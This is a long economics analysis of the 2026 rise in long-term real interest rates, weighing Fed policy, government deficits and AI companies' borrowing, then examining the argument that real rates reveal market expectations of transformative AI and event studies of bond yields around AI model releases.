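Ten-year Treasury yields rose by 0.96 percentage points in the year to early December 2026, while the real yield rose by 1.06, so breakeven inflation fell slightly. It also moved little during the year. FRED's *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* averaged 2.27% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.37% in the second quarter of 2026, and was back at 2.27% by mid-August. Chinn's comparison starts on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so even the wartime rise in yields was mostly a rise in real yields.

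This is surprising because the war drove oil above $110 a barrel and American inflation was already about 3%. Breakeven inflation also depends on how easily investors can sell inflation-linked bonds, so if those bonds became harder to sell, that could have hidden a rise in expected inflation. If that didn't happen, investors seem to have expected the Fed to bring inflation down. That belief can raise real yields, because the Fed lowers inflation by raising the real short rate.

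### Central banks

The Fed raised its policy rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by the summer of 2023, and long-term real yields rose with it. It was raising rates again in 2026. A quarter-point increase on 16 September took the target range to 3.75–4%, and traders expected further increases.

The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three estimates of the term premium, and all three suggest that expected short rates were the main reason for much of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). The estimates differ on how much the premium added. Analysts at the investment firm PIMCO also think that investors mostly revised their view of the Fed.

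The speed of some moves in yields supports them. On 5 November, traders put the chance of two Fed rate rises by the end of January at 11%. A week later, after high inflation figures, they put it at nearly 70%. Over roughly the same days, the ten-year yield rose from 4.86% to 5.07%.

A ten-year yield is roughly an average of rates over ten years, so a few rate rises over the next two years don't directly add much to it. The two-year yield rose by 1.34 points in the year to December, which accounts for 2 × 1.34 ÷ 10, or about 0.27 points, of the rise in the ten-year yield. The other 0.69 points come from years three to ten, for which the implied rate rose by about 0.86 points. So investors either expect the Fed to keep rates high long after this round of inflation, which is close to saying that the natural rate has risen, or want more compensation for risk. A model that attributes the rise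 to expected short rates doesn't explain why those expectations rose.

Central banks also used to hold yields down by buying long-term bonds, which left private investors with less interest-rate risk to carry, so they accepted a smaller term premium. In the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026), Barclays strategist Max Kitson listed the end of that buying among the reasons for higher real yields. The timing fits 2022 and 2023 best, since the Fed stopped adding to its bond holdings in 2022. The end of buying may therefore help explain why yields are higher than in 2021, but it is a poor explanation of why they rose faster in the middle of 2026.

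### Government debt

Governments are borrowing heavily even though their economies are not in recession. Robertson puts the 2026 deficit at about 6% of GDP in the United States ($1.9 trillion), 5% in France and 4% in Britain. British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade, so a purely American cause is not enough to explain the rise. Al Cattermole, a fund manager at Mirabaud, thought defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI in Europe.

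Debt could raise yields in two ways. The first is by increasing the supply of bonds. Five years of deficits at 6% of GDP add at most 30% of GDP to the debt. The calculations from Rachel's model in the section on the fall in real rates imply that this would raise the real rate by 0.1 to 0.4 points, or by about 0.8 points with the larger effect he finds when taxes change too. That is a meaningful part of the four-point rise, but far from all of it.

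The second is a fiscal risk premium, the extra yield investors want because they doubt that the government will bring its debt under control. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has argued for this explanation most persistently. He sees a sign of the premium in American policy, which he thinks is now focused on stopping long-term borrowing costs from rising sharply, and he cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's efforts to double the government's purchases of its own bonds (Fortune, 2026). Another sign, from analysis published by Brookings in 2025, is that weak economic data had stopped lowering Treasury yields. It normally lowers them because investors expect the Fed to cut rates.

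Breakeven inflation, the gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, has held steady. That gap would have widened if investors thought the government would let inflation erode its debt. Any fiscal premium in real rates would therefore have to come from fear of outright default, the volume of long-term bonds, or an expectation that the Fed will keep real rates high for years to fight inflation caused by deficits. The third explanation is the most plausible, but it is as much a forecast of monetary policy as a risk premium.

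Timing is also a problem for the deficit explanation. The American deficit was already about 6% of GDP in 2024, when the ten-year real yield fell below 2%. Fear of deficits could have grown while the deficit stayed the same, but that explanation is hard to test.

### Borrowing by AI companies

In 2026 the hyperscalers, the large technology companies that build the data centres that run AI, began borrowing on a scale that could plausibly affect government bonds. The five biggest (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) issued an average of $28 billion of American corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures cited in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts almost $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide for 2026. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh agreed in September that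 "the competition for capital is real" and that it partly explained higher yields. He also cited stronger growth and the war, but not the deficit.

Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes how two economists at AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, measured the effect of individual deals. Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia compared yields on the days the five companies announced bond issues with yields on other days. They used 14 issues between January 2023 and October 2026 and left out deals that coincided with major economic data releases.

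| Change on announcement days compared with other days | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 3.8 |
| Real yield | 3.1 |
| Term premium | 2.5 |
| Breakeven inflation | No significant change |
| Expected short rates | No significant change |

If none of the effect wore off, fourteen deals at 3.1 basis points each would have raised the real yield by about 0.43 percentage points, compared with an actual rise of 1.49 points from January 2023 to October 2026. Lu and Xia note that BIS research suggests such effects are short-lived, which would make the total much smaller. They also note that investors often know about large deals in advance, which would make it larger. Another difficulty is that companies prefer to announce deals on days when investors are optimistic, and yields often rise on such days anyway.

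Counting bonds may also miss some of the effect, because a company that spends its own profits on data centres instead of holding them in Treasury bills reduces the supply of savings just as a borrower does. Total AI investment is therefore a better measure. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put capital spending at $750–850 billion a year, or about 0.7% of world GDP and 2.5% of American GDP. In Rachel and Smith's framework, a shift in desired saving or investment equal to 1% of GDP moves the rate by a little under a quarter of a point. AI spending would then add 0.15 points if capital moved freely around the world and about 0.6 if the United States had to finance it alone. Both figures are too high because they include spending that would have happened without the boom.

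An effect of a few tenths of a point from AI borrowing is worth explaining, but it comes too late to account for most of the rise. The ten-year real yield had already risen 2.66 percentage points of its eventual four by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. AI borrowing could explain only the changes since 2025.

Some investors doubt this explanation even for that period. PIMCO's analysts say the role of hyperscalers' borrowing in the 2026 rise is overstated. Analysts at MSCI point out that hyperscalers used to borrow at rates close to the government's but now pay ordinary corporate rates, so their bonds are no longer as close substitutes for Treasuries. AMRO's results are also hard to reconcile with Lawler's. AMRO found that bond deals seem to move the term premium, whereas in the three models Lawler compared, much of the 2026 rise comes from expected short rates.

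### The AI sell-off of November 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply after the midterm elections in the first week of November 2026, as investors worried about tighter rules on AI and data-centre permits. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treated the week as a natural experiment, reasoning that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen that week.

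Brooks first looked at the American jobs report of 6 November, which showed 165,000 new jobs against a forecast of 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points that day. Brooks thinks that if investors believed American growth depended on AI, and had just lost faith in AI, the yield should have risen by less than it usually does after a surprise of that size. He considers 5 points too large a rise to fit that explanation. He also compared the week's changes in yields. The two-year and ten-year yields fell, but the forward rate for the ten years starting ten years from now did not. He concluded that mounting fiscal stress, and not AI, explains the rise in long-term yields.

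The test does provide evidence against a large effect. If investors' hopes for AI had added a full percentage point to the distant forward rate, and the sell-off had reduced those hopes by a quarter, the rate should have dropped by about 25 basis points, which would probably be noticeable on a chart.

It is much weaker evidence about an effect of the size that the figures above suggest. If AI adds 0.4 points to the rate and the news cut expected AI investment by a tenth, the rate should have fallen by 4 basis points. The ten-year yield moved five times as far within the following week because traders changed their expectations of Fed policy, so nobody could detect a 4-basis-point effect in one week of data.

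Other news that week could also have moved yields. The elections may have changed what investors expected from taxes and spending, the jobs report was strong, and the Treasury decided in early November not to cut its auctions of long-dated bonds straight away. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that some investors had expected a cut. Their disappointment would push up long-term yields in particular, and could have hidden a fall caused by AI. Brooks might fairly answer that this is a fiscal explanation too, but then the week wouldn't be a test of AI's effect on yields.

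A further objection is that Brooks's forward rate covers roughly 2036 to 2046, while the companies are borrowing to build data centres now. An investment boom that lasts five years should mostly raise yields on bonds of up to ten years, and those yields did fall during the AI sell-off. But that fall doesn't confirm the AI explanation, because both sides would predict it. People who sell shares in a panic often buy Treasuries with the money, which lowers yields. MarketWatch describes this happening in October, when yields fell from a 24-year high as AI shares dropped.

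Brooks also finds that total corporate borrowing, relative to corporate income, is nowhere near its level in the technology boom around 2000. Public borrowing, by contrast, is large by historical standards. These comparisons are a good reason to expect government debt to affect the level of yields more than AI debt does. They are weaker evidence about why yields changed in 2026, when AI borrowing grew several times over and the deficit hardly moved. Covitz and Engstrom find that a higher risk premium explains most of the recent rise in distant forward rates. This fits Brooks's view, but it also fits a market with too many long bonds from every kind of borrower.

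### Fed officials on AI and the natural rate

If AI is raising the natural rate, the Fed has to set higher interest rates just to stay neutral, and its officials disagree about how to respond. Fed governor Michael Barr, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), gave the standard argument that faster growth raises the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. He had modestly raised his own long-run estimate in 2025 because of higher productivity growth. He thought the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cutting rates, and that data centres competing for scarce electricity could raise inflation for a while.

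Warsh's remarks in September show that he agrees with part of Barr's case, that AI borrowing is raising yields now. But he expects AI to expand what the economy can produce and eventually lower inflation. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when the extra supply will arrive and whether the Fed should act before it does.

Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, explained in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) why AI's effect on the natural rate depends on how long the productivity gains last. In the simplest model, the natural rate moves with expected growth, one for one if γ is 1. If AI raises productivity by 2% this year but half of the gain disappears next year, people expect growth to be a point lower than usual, so the natural rate falls by a point. If AI instead adds a point to growth every year for a decade, the natural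 rate rises by a point. Lower production costs clearly outweigh stronger demand only in the first case.

Musalem doubts that the data show either yet. His staff estimated a 25% probability that the American economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026, when output per hour grew at only 0.8%. Investors and firms are already spending in anticipation of gains that may come later, so demand has risen before supply. He would rather keep policy tight and cut rates if the gains arrive, because loosening policy for gains that don't arrive would leave the Fed with high inflation and no productivity boom to reduce it.

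Supporters of easier policy often cite the late 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised a productivity boom and chose not to raise rates. Musalem replies that Greenspan didn't lower rates because of the boom either. The policy rate stayed above 5% while core inflation fell towards 2%, so the real rate was above 3%. After the September 2026 rate rise, with inflation at about 3%, the real policy rate was only about 1%.

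Lisa Cook, another governor, suggested in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that the investment boom may have pushed the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, but that this could reverse once firms have the productivity gains, or if AI shifts income towards the rich, who save more of it. Faster productivity growth could also lower rates by improving the government's finances. Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points in this way, if investors fully believed in it.

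If Cook is right, AI could have a large effect on expected short rates without changing the yield on a long bond. Suppose investors expect AI to keep the real short rate one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be for ten years, and then half a point lower for the next twenty. The ten-year yield would rise by one point, and the thirty-year yield wouldn't change.

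## What is the argument from real rates to AI timelines, and where can it fail?

In January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay arguing that low long-term real rates were evidence against the early arrival of transformative AI. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI will either raise economic growth to about 30% a year or cause human extinction.
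2. People who expect either of these save less.
3. When people save less, long-term real interest rates rise.
4. Bond prices reflect the information that investors have about AI.
5. Long-term real rates are low.
6. So markets do not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years.

The thirty-year US real rate was still below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. By comparison, if everyone were certain of 30% growth, the Euler equation with γ = 1 and ρ = 1% would give a real rate of 31%.

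The British bond also shows why the level of a long yield can't be read literally as a growth forecast. With the same γ and ρ, a yield of −2.4% implies that buyers expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year, or more than 80% over fifty years. Nobody expected that, so something other than growth, such as demand for safe assets, must have been holding the yield down. It could also have hidden some optimism about AI.

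Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because good and bad outcomes from AI push rates in the same direction. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom might raise or lower their prices. In the simplest model, a share is worth its dividend divided by ρ + (γ − 1)g. With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 3% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 25 times, because investors discount future profits more heavily. If γ is below one, the price rises instead. Public shareholders might also miss out on the profits from AI if the company that builds the decisive system is private or the government takes its profits.

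The essay argues that either markets are right, and people who expect transformative AI soon should change their minds, or markets are wrong, and those people can make a lot of money by betting that real rates will rise. A third possibility is that investors do expect transformative AI and the theory linking it to interest rates is wrong. Any test of whether a price is right also has to assume a theory of what the right price would be, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they treat premises 2 and 3 as safe because every mainstream model supports them. The strongest objections since then have been to those two premises.

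*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) drew a bolder conclusion from weaker data. It cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving within twenty years. But a one-year rate mostly reflects expectations for the next year, so it could be 1.2% even if every investor expected a boom in 2035.

### What the authors claim now

In March 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. His conclusion was narrower than the essay's. He thought rates ruled out the most extreme scenario over a short horizon, and that markets did not expect it in the next five, ten, or perhaps twenty years. He no longer mentioned a horizon of 30 to 50 years, and he considered a rapid acceleration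 quite possible in the long run.

In a 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said he was substantially more optimistic about transformative AI than markets were, and had moved at least half of his working time to the economics of AI. Because markets are better at pricing events that are close, he found interest rates most useful as a reason to doubt very short timelines, such as the AI 2027 scenario, in which human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2028.

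Higher yields have also raised the growth forecast from the essay's own method. That method fits a line through past yields and later growth, though Chow and colleagues warned against taking the line seriously. At an American ten-year yield of 1.6%, the line gave a forecast of 2.6% growth a year. The 2.91% yield of early December 2026 gives about 4%, which would make for a very good decade but is far below 30%.

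### Transformative AI without fast growth or extinction

The 30% figure comes from work by Tom Davidson. Growth was about 0.3% a year before the industrial revolution and has been about 3% since, so another tenfold jump would make it 30%. At that pace, the economy would double every 2.6 years. China grew about 10% a year for three decades, and no large economy has sustained much faster growth.

The argument therefore concerns how AI affects consumption and survival, and we can learn little from it about what AI can do. An investor might expect AI to match people at every office task by 2030, but also expect construction, regulation and electricity supply to limit growth to 5%. That investor would have no reason to demand a much higher real rate. Halperin also accepts that interest rates would not rise if AI systems built a separate robot economy in a desert without raising human consumption.

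Whether growth speeds up gradually or suddenly matters much less. A thirty-year yield responds to a boom as long as consumption ends up much higher before the bond matures. But GDP can grow for some time without consumption rising if most of the extra output goes into data centres and power stations.

### New goods

Growth has less effect on interest rates if an extra dollar will buy things that don't exist today. The economist Phil Trammell, who developed this objection, gives the example of a rich warrior in Genghis Khan's Golden Horde, who could buy little with an extra dollar except another horse. A rich person today can spend it on flights or medicine. If AI leads to drugs that add decades to a life, people might save more to buy them.

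A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a household spreads its spending evenly over all available goods, and an extra unit of any good is worth less the more of that good the household already has. If spending grows at g and the number of goods grows at n, the household's consumption of each good grows at only g − n. The real rate is then

r = ρ + γ(g − n)

With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and 30% growth, the real rate is 31% if there are no new goods, 11% if the number of goods grows by 20% a year, and 2% if it grows by 29% a year. New goods can therefore greatly weaken the signal, but they hide it completely only if they account for almost all growth.

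Better versions of existing goods have a different effect, and they lower interest rates only if γ is below one. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, gives the example of televisions, which have become both cheaper and better. Decker argues that if goods improve greatly at the same price, a future dollar is worth more, so people will save more and interest rates will fall. If every good becomes twice as useful, a dollar does buy twice as much usefulness, but each unit of usefulness is worth only 2^(−γ) of its old value because the household has twice as much. The dollar is therefore worth the same as before if γ = 1 and half as much if γ = 2.

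Halperin calls the new-goods objection one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis, and gives two replies. The first is that growth has always brought new goods, yet faster expected growth still goes with higher real rates. This is fair, but the average effect in his own regressions was only 0.53 points per point of growth. If γ is 1, the formula above gives that number when new goods make up nearly half of growth. Forecasting errors could also explain it, so the regressions can't show how important new goods have been. Halperin knows of no definitive study that divides past growth into new goods and more of the old ones.

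His second reply is that with 30% growth, people will be able to afford life extension without having saved for it. That would be true of any one treatment at a moderate price. But the reply fails if AI keeps producing things that rich people badly want, because an extra dollar would then continue to matter to them.

### Who gets the gains

Halperin has noticed that people in San Francisco who expect transformative AI soon tend to either save less or save more. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, has been putting less into his children's college fund. Those who save more do so because they are afraid of losing their jobs. If this second group sets the price of bonds, premise 2 fails even though everyone believes a boom is coming.

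The fear of losing a job can greatly lower the real rate at which a worker is willing to lend. A worker with γ = 1 and ρ = 1% whose consumption normally grows by 2% a year would lend at about 3%. If the worker also sees a 3% chance each year that AI will cut their consumption in half, that rate drops to about −0.1%, because an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them after the cut.

Caleb Maresca of New York University built a 2026 model around this mechanism. In the model, as described by Marginal Revolution, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to passages quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, workers who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The gains go to people who own risky capital, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises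 from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when firms adopt AI very quickly.

Chow and colleagues had answered a simpler version of this objection in 2023. They argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite expects to become very rich, its reluctance to save will be the main influence on rates. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. In 2025 Halperin added an argument about timing. Suppose workers' fears hold the rate at zero for five years, after which the rich own everything and their consumption grows by 30% a year. A ten-year yield averages the rates over the two periods, so it would still be around 15%.

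This reply works only if the rich can borrow a great deal. Workers who expect to be poor in 2035 most want money then, so they buy the bonds that pay out that year. Owners of AI companies would rather sell such bonds, since they expect to have plenty of money. If they could sell as many as they liked, they would borrow at zero to buy assets returning more than 20% until the safe rate rose. So Maresca's result holds only if the risk of the investment or limits on their credit stop them. The hyperscalers' bond issues since 2025 suggest that credit limits are not very tight for the largest companies. But corporate bonds are not perfect substitutes for Treasuries, and many other owners of AI wealth can't borrow on that scale.

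Workers' fears don't always lower interest rates. An earlier model, in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and that each household's share of the income from AI labour then depends on how much capital it owns. Households therefore race to accumulate capital beforehand. A parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. With λ = 0 every household gets the same share, and the model is equivalent to that of Chow and colleagues without extinction. With λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share.

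The table gives the real interest rates in the model's first year under two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra (%) | Thirty-year rate, Cotra (%) | One-year rate, Metaculus (%) | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 7.21 | 3.07 | 5.66 |
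| 1 | 9.85 | 12.22 | 16.34 | 12.47 |
| 4 | 10.87 | 13.29 | 18.51 | 15.44 |

In this model, a rush to save surprisingly raises interest rates. Capital pays a return and also earns a claim on future AI labour, while a bond pays only interest, so households hold bonds only if the interest makes up for the missing claim. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because everyone is buying it. Nobody gains from the rush, since all households save equally and end up with equal claims.

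The result depends on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's claim on AI labour. If a household with $100,000 in Treasuries could claim as much AI labour as one with $100,000 in machines, the two assets would have to pay the same return. A race for wealth would then lower interest rates, because that return would fall as savings piled up. Households in the model also start by saving about 80% of national output, which Maresca admits is extreme, so the size of the increase in rates is hard to take seriously. Still, people might well prefer AI shares to government bonds if only the shares gave them a claim on AI labour.

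Maresca thinks his two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks. If the 2025 model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues thought, but if the 2026 model is right, low rates are no evidence against it.

A third model has rates rising first and falling later. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake and therefore save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

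r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they care about being wealthy. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If AI triples the owners' wealth, it falls to 1%. The owners are not looking for safety, and they would save more even if every asset were equally risky. During the boom that gets the economy there, however, firms compete for funds to build AI capital and the rate goes up.

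Fed governor Lisa Cook suggested a similar pattern for the neutral rate, and here too the thirty-year yield might not move. But Caballero's economy eventually stops growing, and his numbers are only illustrative. While the owners' consumption is growing, its growth rate still adds to the interest rate one for one, as in the Euler equation. The model is therefore a better guide to the years after an AI boom than to a long period of 30% growth.

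The government would also get part of the gains. Kung and Paron expect faster growth to lower Treasury yields, based on tax revenue growing by 1.07% for every 1% of GDP growth. That fall could offset the rise in yields from a modest growth forecast, but not from a forecast of 30% growth, because better public finances can only remove the compensation for default that is already in the yield.

### Would people who expected extinction save less?

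In the Euler equation, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds a point to the real rate. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and you can borrow at 0%. If you borrow $10, you expect to repay only $5, because you repay nothing if humanity is extinct. You would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

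The risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers safe rates if bonds would still pay. In the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of losing 40% of consumption lowers them by about 1.8 points. If investors think such a disaster is a little over half as likely as extinction, this effect cancels the rise in rates from extinction risk, and if they think it is more likely than that, fear of AI lowers safe rates. But the government might default in the disaster. If it repaid only 36% of its debts, the risk of disaster would have no effect on yields, and if it repaid less, yields would rise.

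Forecasts of AI risk often don't separate extinction from disempowerment. In a 2022 survey cited by Chow and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher who answered gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The difference matters a great deal for bond yields, because people who survived but lost control of the world might still be able to collect interest.

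There is little direct evidence on how fear of extinction affects saving, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals who learned that they would live longer or die sooner:

- In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people saved more and spent more on education.
- Also in Malawi, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy that they would probably live longer, and they invested more in farming and livestock.
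- In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- Americans who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after accounting for income and attitudes to risk.

These results support the idea that people save less when they expect a shorter life. The evidence on college is weaker, because education is useless to someone who dies before using it, while money can go to their children. Extinction would remove the reason to save for children too, so it could reduce saving more than these studies found. But people may respond less to a disputed forecast of extinction from AI than to a personal diagnosis, which is hard to ignore.

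Evidence from the Cold War would be more relevant, but Chow and colleagues have described it in contradictory ways. In a 2023 essay, they reported that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In a paper ten months later, they reported that a higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate, both in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and over time. Even if the accounts agreed, the evidence would be only partly relevant, because most people would survive many kinds of nuclear war.

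An ordinary household gains little by adjusting its spending to a small risk of extinction. Take a household with log utility that plans to spend $100,000 a year for forty years and can save or borrow at 0%. If it comes to believe there is a 10% chance that the world will end after ten years, its best plan is to spend about $108,000 a year for the first ten years and $97,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth about $110 a year to the household. With a 50% chance, the benefit is more than 5% of its spending, which most people would notice. Extinction risk might therefore not affect bond yields until many people thought it was large.

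### Who would correct a wrong price?

Even if households ignore AI, professional investors could move bond yields by betting against bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that such investors could gain about $1 trillion. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, whose prices would fall by about 4% for each percentage point that yields rose. A 3-point rise would cost holders about $2 trillion, about half of it on bonds with more than ten years left to maturity.

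They suggest selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing bonds and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. This has worked since they published the essay. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.73% in May 2026, which would have cut the price of a typical fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about a fifth. But they don't think AI was the reason, so the profit is not evidence that the market had overlooked AI.

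An investor who is right about the distant future can still go bankrupt before the bet pays off. Suppose someone had bet against the same kind of fund at the end of 2019, when the thirty-year real yield was 0.52%. By August 2021 the yield had fallen to −0.31%, and the bet would have lost about 17%. Anyone who bet six times their own capital would have lost all of it, even though the yield later rose by three percentage points. Halperin accepts that mispricing lasts longer when the payoff is far away. For example, four years before an American presidential election, prediction markets give implausible candidates too high a chance, because betting against them ties up money for years.

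Much of the evidence that markets foresee surprising events concerns short periods. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bomb used lithium because a lithium producer's shares had risen 461% while those of companies producing other metals had not. This shows that a few informed people can move a price when the payoff is close, but not that they could correct a market's mistake about the 2040s.

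Investors who expect an AI boom also have better bets than shorting Treasuries. Halperin noted in 2025 that Nvidia's share price had risen about 1,000% since the essay came out, so someone with limited money who believed in transformative AI would have done far better buying Nvidia than betting against Treasuries. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects interest rates to rise as bond traders start to take AI seriously, had about $1.5 billion in his investment fund that year, equal to less than 0.01% of the Treasuries in private hands in 2023. Halperin replies that prices depend on the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling and is probably better informed than the average trader. But if the best-informed people put their money into AI shares, the marginal trader in Treasuries may know much less about AI than they do.

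Timing is also a problem, because the bet pays off when other investors change their minds, and that must happen while money is still useful. Nobody could collect after extinction, and after years of 30% growth the winner would already be rich and need the money less. An investor who expects transformative AI therefore has to predict that others will come to agree well before it arrives.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market might never get the chance to react if an AI system took over the world overnight. They think anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that the takeover would be sudden and that markets forecast very poorly. Halperin also thinks complete secrecy is unlikely, because data centres are visible and information leaks. He cites research on coups the CIA planned during the Cold War, which found that shares in companies that stood to benefit rose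 before the coups.

Their other suggestion doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. People who think rates are too low can borrow now and spend the money, on AI safety research for example. But households and charities borrow at higher rates than the government does, and lenders want collateral. No one will lend a nurse $1 million just because she expects to be rich in 2040. Someone who has borrowed as much as lenders allow can't push rates higher, however certain they are that rates are too low.

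## How do bond yields react to AI news?

Ageing, public debt and central banks all affect long-term real yields, so the level of yields is a poor guide to what investors expect from AI. An event study avoids part of this problem by looking only at how yields change around dates when investors learned something about AI. Ageing is too slow to explain much of a change in yields over a month. Inflation figures and Fed decisions can move yields in that time, but if their timing is unrelated to AI news, they should raise yields about as often as they lower them.

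If yields typically move 25 basis points in a month for other reasons, a 10-point effect of AI can't be detected in a single month. Averaging over 30 separate months reduces the random part to about 25 ÷ √30, or 4.6 points, so the effect can be detected.

Government bonds suit this method better than shares do. A safe bond's payment is fixed, so its price changes only when investors change how much they value money on the payment date, while a share price also moves with expected profits. Economists still need a theory to explain why yields changed, and the theories in the previous section differ on which way yields should move.

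### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main AI model. They chose these companies because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Treasury yields fall by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities and are still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields fall too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole reason.

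Andrews and Farboodi's main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it. Thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days, but the period contains only about 800 trading days, so a typical day falls in more than two windows. A simple average would count the same fall in yields several times. They therefore use a regression that divides each day's change among all the releases whose windows include it, assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

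They used two main tests to check whether chance could produce such a fall. In the permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same years, repeated this 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates gave an equally extreme result. The test is valid if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random, but the dates may be related because companies may hurry to answer a rival's release.

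The time-shift test allows for that. Andrews and Farboodi kept the release dates and the gaps between them, and moved the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The test assumes yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so they left out the eight release dates after 7 July 2025.

They also sorted the releases into good and bad news about AI progress, using Metaculus forecasts of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the p-values for changes in ten-year yields. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if the releases had no effect.

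| Ten-year yield | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time shift, ±15 days | Time shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, all 30 releases | under 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| TIPS, all 30 releases | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Treasury, 17 good-news releases | under 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| TIPS, 17 good-news releases | under 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Treasury, 13 bad-news releases | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
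| TIPS, 13 bad-news releases | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Andrews and Farboodi tested many maturities, which makes a chance result more likely, so they also calculated p-values that correct for this. For the 17 good-news releases, the corrected p-values are 0.007 and 0.030 over the shorter window, and 0.040 and 0.120 over the longer one. This is fairly good evidence that yields fell around these releases, but weaker evidence that the fall lasted six weeks.

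Yields also fell more when the Metaculus date moved further forward. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation between the two was 0.61 over the shorter window. Over the longer window it was 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

### Drift, clusters and other news

Yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks might explain this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But seven days is only five trading days, so rumours would have had to reach bond traders much earlier than that. Alternatively, something unrelated may have lowered yields, and the releases happened to follow.

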